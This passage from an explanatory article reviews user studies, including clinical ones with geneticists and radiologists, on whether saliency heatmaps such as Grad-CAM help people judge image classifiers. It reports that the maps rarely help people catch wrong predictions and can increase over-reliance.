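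One result favours the maps. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the ImageNet results by how common each kind of photograph is, people with heatmaps were right about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 85% for people with only the confidence score. For Grad-CAM, the gain came mainly from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, where people accepted 98% of the labels with the map and 92% without it. People with the map therefore rejected fewer correct labels, but the map didn't help them find errors. On dog photographs, a rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.5 was right 81% of the time, and people did worse than this rule with or without a heatmap.

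### Convincing maps for wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones by the explanation alone. The study hid the labels so that the 50 participants in each experiment couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the Grad-CAM map for a single prediction. They believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

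In another task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different species, and had to choose the one for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which species the classifier had predicted, and participants identified it 53.6% of the time even when the prediction was wrong. In those cases, the maps gave participants some idea of the classifier's prediction but very little of the bird's actual species, as one would expect from faithful maps of a wrong decision.

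Kim and colleagues compared these results with chance rather than with a group that saw no maps, because participants without labels or maps would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the maps caused people to believe two thirds of the wrong predictions. People may tend to believe predictions anyway, as the group without maps did in the dog experiment.

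Participants also didn't seem to be checking by eye whether the map matched the object's location. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a map covered the object and how much people believed the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between map-object overlap and people's accuracy, but checked this only on correctly labelled photographs.

Maps for wrong answers often look reasonable. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people misclassified photographs of animals and asked whether the maps justified the mistake. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, nine attribution methods averaged between 3.11 and 3.38, though each survey had only 20 to 25 responses. Samuel and colleagues count a high rating as a merit, since a good explanation should make sense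 of a mistake, but it is a drawback for someone who wants the map to warn them of errors.

### Predicting the model and finding its biases

Attribution maps can teach people something about a model even if they don't expose its errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would recognise the cat or horse in a new photograph. Participants saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's result for each, and half also saw attribution maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

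People with maps predicted the classifier's result correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The maps also drew attention to visible features such as legs and outlines, which made up 84% of the features mentioned by people with maps and 55% of those mentioned by people without them. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background.

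Predicting a model's output is a different skill from judging whether that output is correct. Even with the improvement, participants who saw maps anticipated only 49% of the classifier's false detections and 44% of its misses. Across all groups, people expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the photographs.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. They don't reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

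In five of the reviewed studies, people predicted whether the model would be right, which is the task closest to catching errors. Maps helped in two of these studies, including the one with cats and horses, and didn't help in two others. In the fifth, maps helped when the model was wrong but not when it was right.

Maps most consistently helped people find a model's general biases. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they still didn't reject it completely. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test of the husky classifier, people trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations. In both cases, as with the dermatologist who rejected the melanoma classifier, people were judging a whole model rather than single outputs.

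Müller argues that maps help when people need to know *where* the model finds its evidence. In three experiments, Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers. Maps helped when the model had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong answers. Maps shown as feedback during training also helped people learn to recognise unfamiliar categories. But Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify images, whether the task is easy or hard.

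### Clinicians

Most of these experiments used lay people, who may not know enough about dog breeds or birds to judge a map. Doctors know what the evidence for a diagnosis looks like, so they might do better.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists answered once on their own and again after seeing a model's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points in the group without maps and by 20.5 points in the group with them. When the model was right, accuracy rose by 19.0 points without maps and 14.6 points with them, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

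After a wrong prediction, geneticists who had seen maps lost more confidence in their own diagnoses than those who hadn't (0.15 points compared with 0.06 on a five-point scale). Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps led them to look more critically at these photographs. The extra doubt didn't lead to better diagnoses, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students on X-rays of hands and arms. Participants first judged each image on their own, then saw the model's heatmap, and finally saw its diagnosis and confidence. The table shows their accuracy at each stage.

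| Model's diagnosis | No help | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap didn't help participants when the model was right, and their accuracy fell slightly when the model was wrong. On X-rays that showed an injury, the heatmap lowered accuracy significantly. But participants didn't know the model's diagnosis at that stage, so they couldn't have noticed a mismatch between the diagnosis and the heatmap. When the model was wrong, they still did worse with both the heatmap and the diagnosis than on their own. Because every participant saw the heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the diagnosis alone would have misled them more.

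The result was much better in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), where three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But the reading with maps always came second, so familiarity with the images could explain part of the gain. The maps were also unusually good at locating tumours, with their highest point on the tumour in 91% of cases. A map that marks a tumour can help a radiologist find it without helping them notice that the model is wrong, and the reported accuracies don't separate cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

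These recent experiments don't change the overall findings much. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They conclude that studies more often link attribution maps to better opinions of a system, but that the maps' effect on decisions and over-reliance is less clear. Several studies linked explanations based on examples or concepts to better results on objective measures as well, which fits the advantage of showing people similar photographs on ImageNet.

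### How a map can increase over-reliance

Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's outputs when one should have rejected them, can occur without a map. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes experiments in which wrong AI prompts misled radiologists, and a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

A map can lead people to catch fewer errors by making them more likely to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. In the dog experiment, people with Grad-CAM maps accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the right labels and 2.2 points more of the wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 labels were wrong, they would accept about 22 more right labels and 4 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise even though people caught fewer errors, so a study that reported only accuracy would show a benefit.

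Better-looking maps don't necessarily solve this problem. Among the studies in Müller's review, Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps can lead people to agree with predictions whether or not they are correct. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more with predictions the model was unsure of and less with confident ones. The maps therefore interfered with people's use of the model's confidence, which takes less computation than a map and is often a better warning of error. Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped physicians recognise a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

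People may still want the maps. In the bird and object experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions and judged the tone of reviews. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

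These text experiments predate today's chatbots, so they don't show how well people catch errors when a chatbot highlights the passages behind its answer. People may do better in that case. Fok and Weld, whom Müller cites, argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the output. A lay person can't tell from a heatmap on a dog's head which breed has such a head, but a reader can compare a highlighted sentence with the answer. That comparison could reveal that the model misread its source, but not that the source is out of date, as with the shop's old returns policy. The highlighted sentence might then make the wrong answer more convincing.
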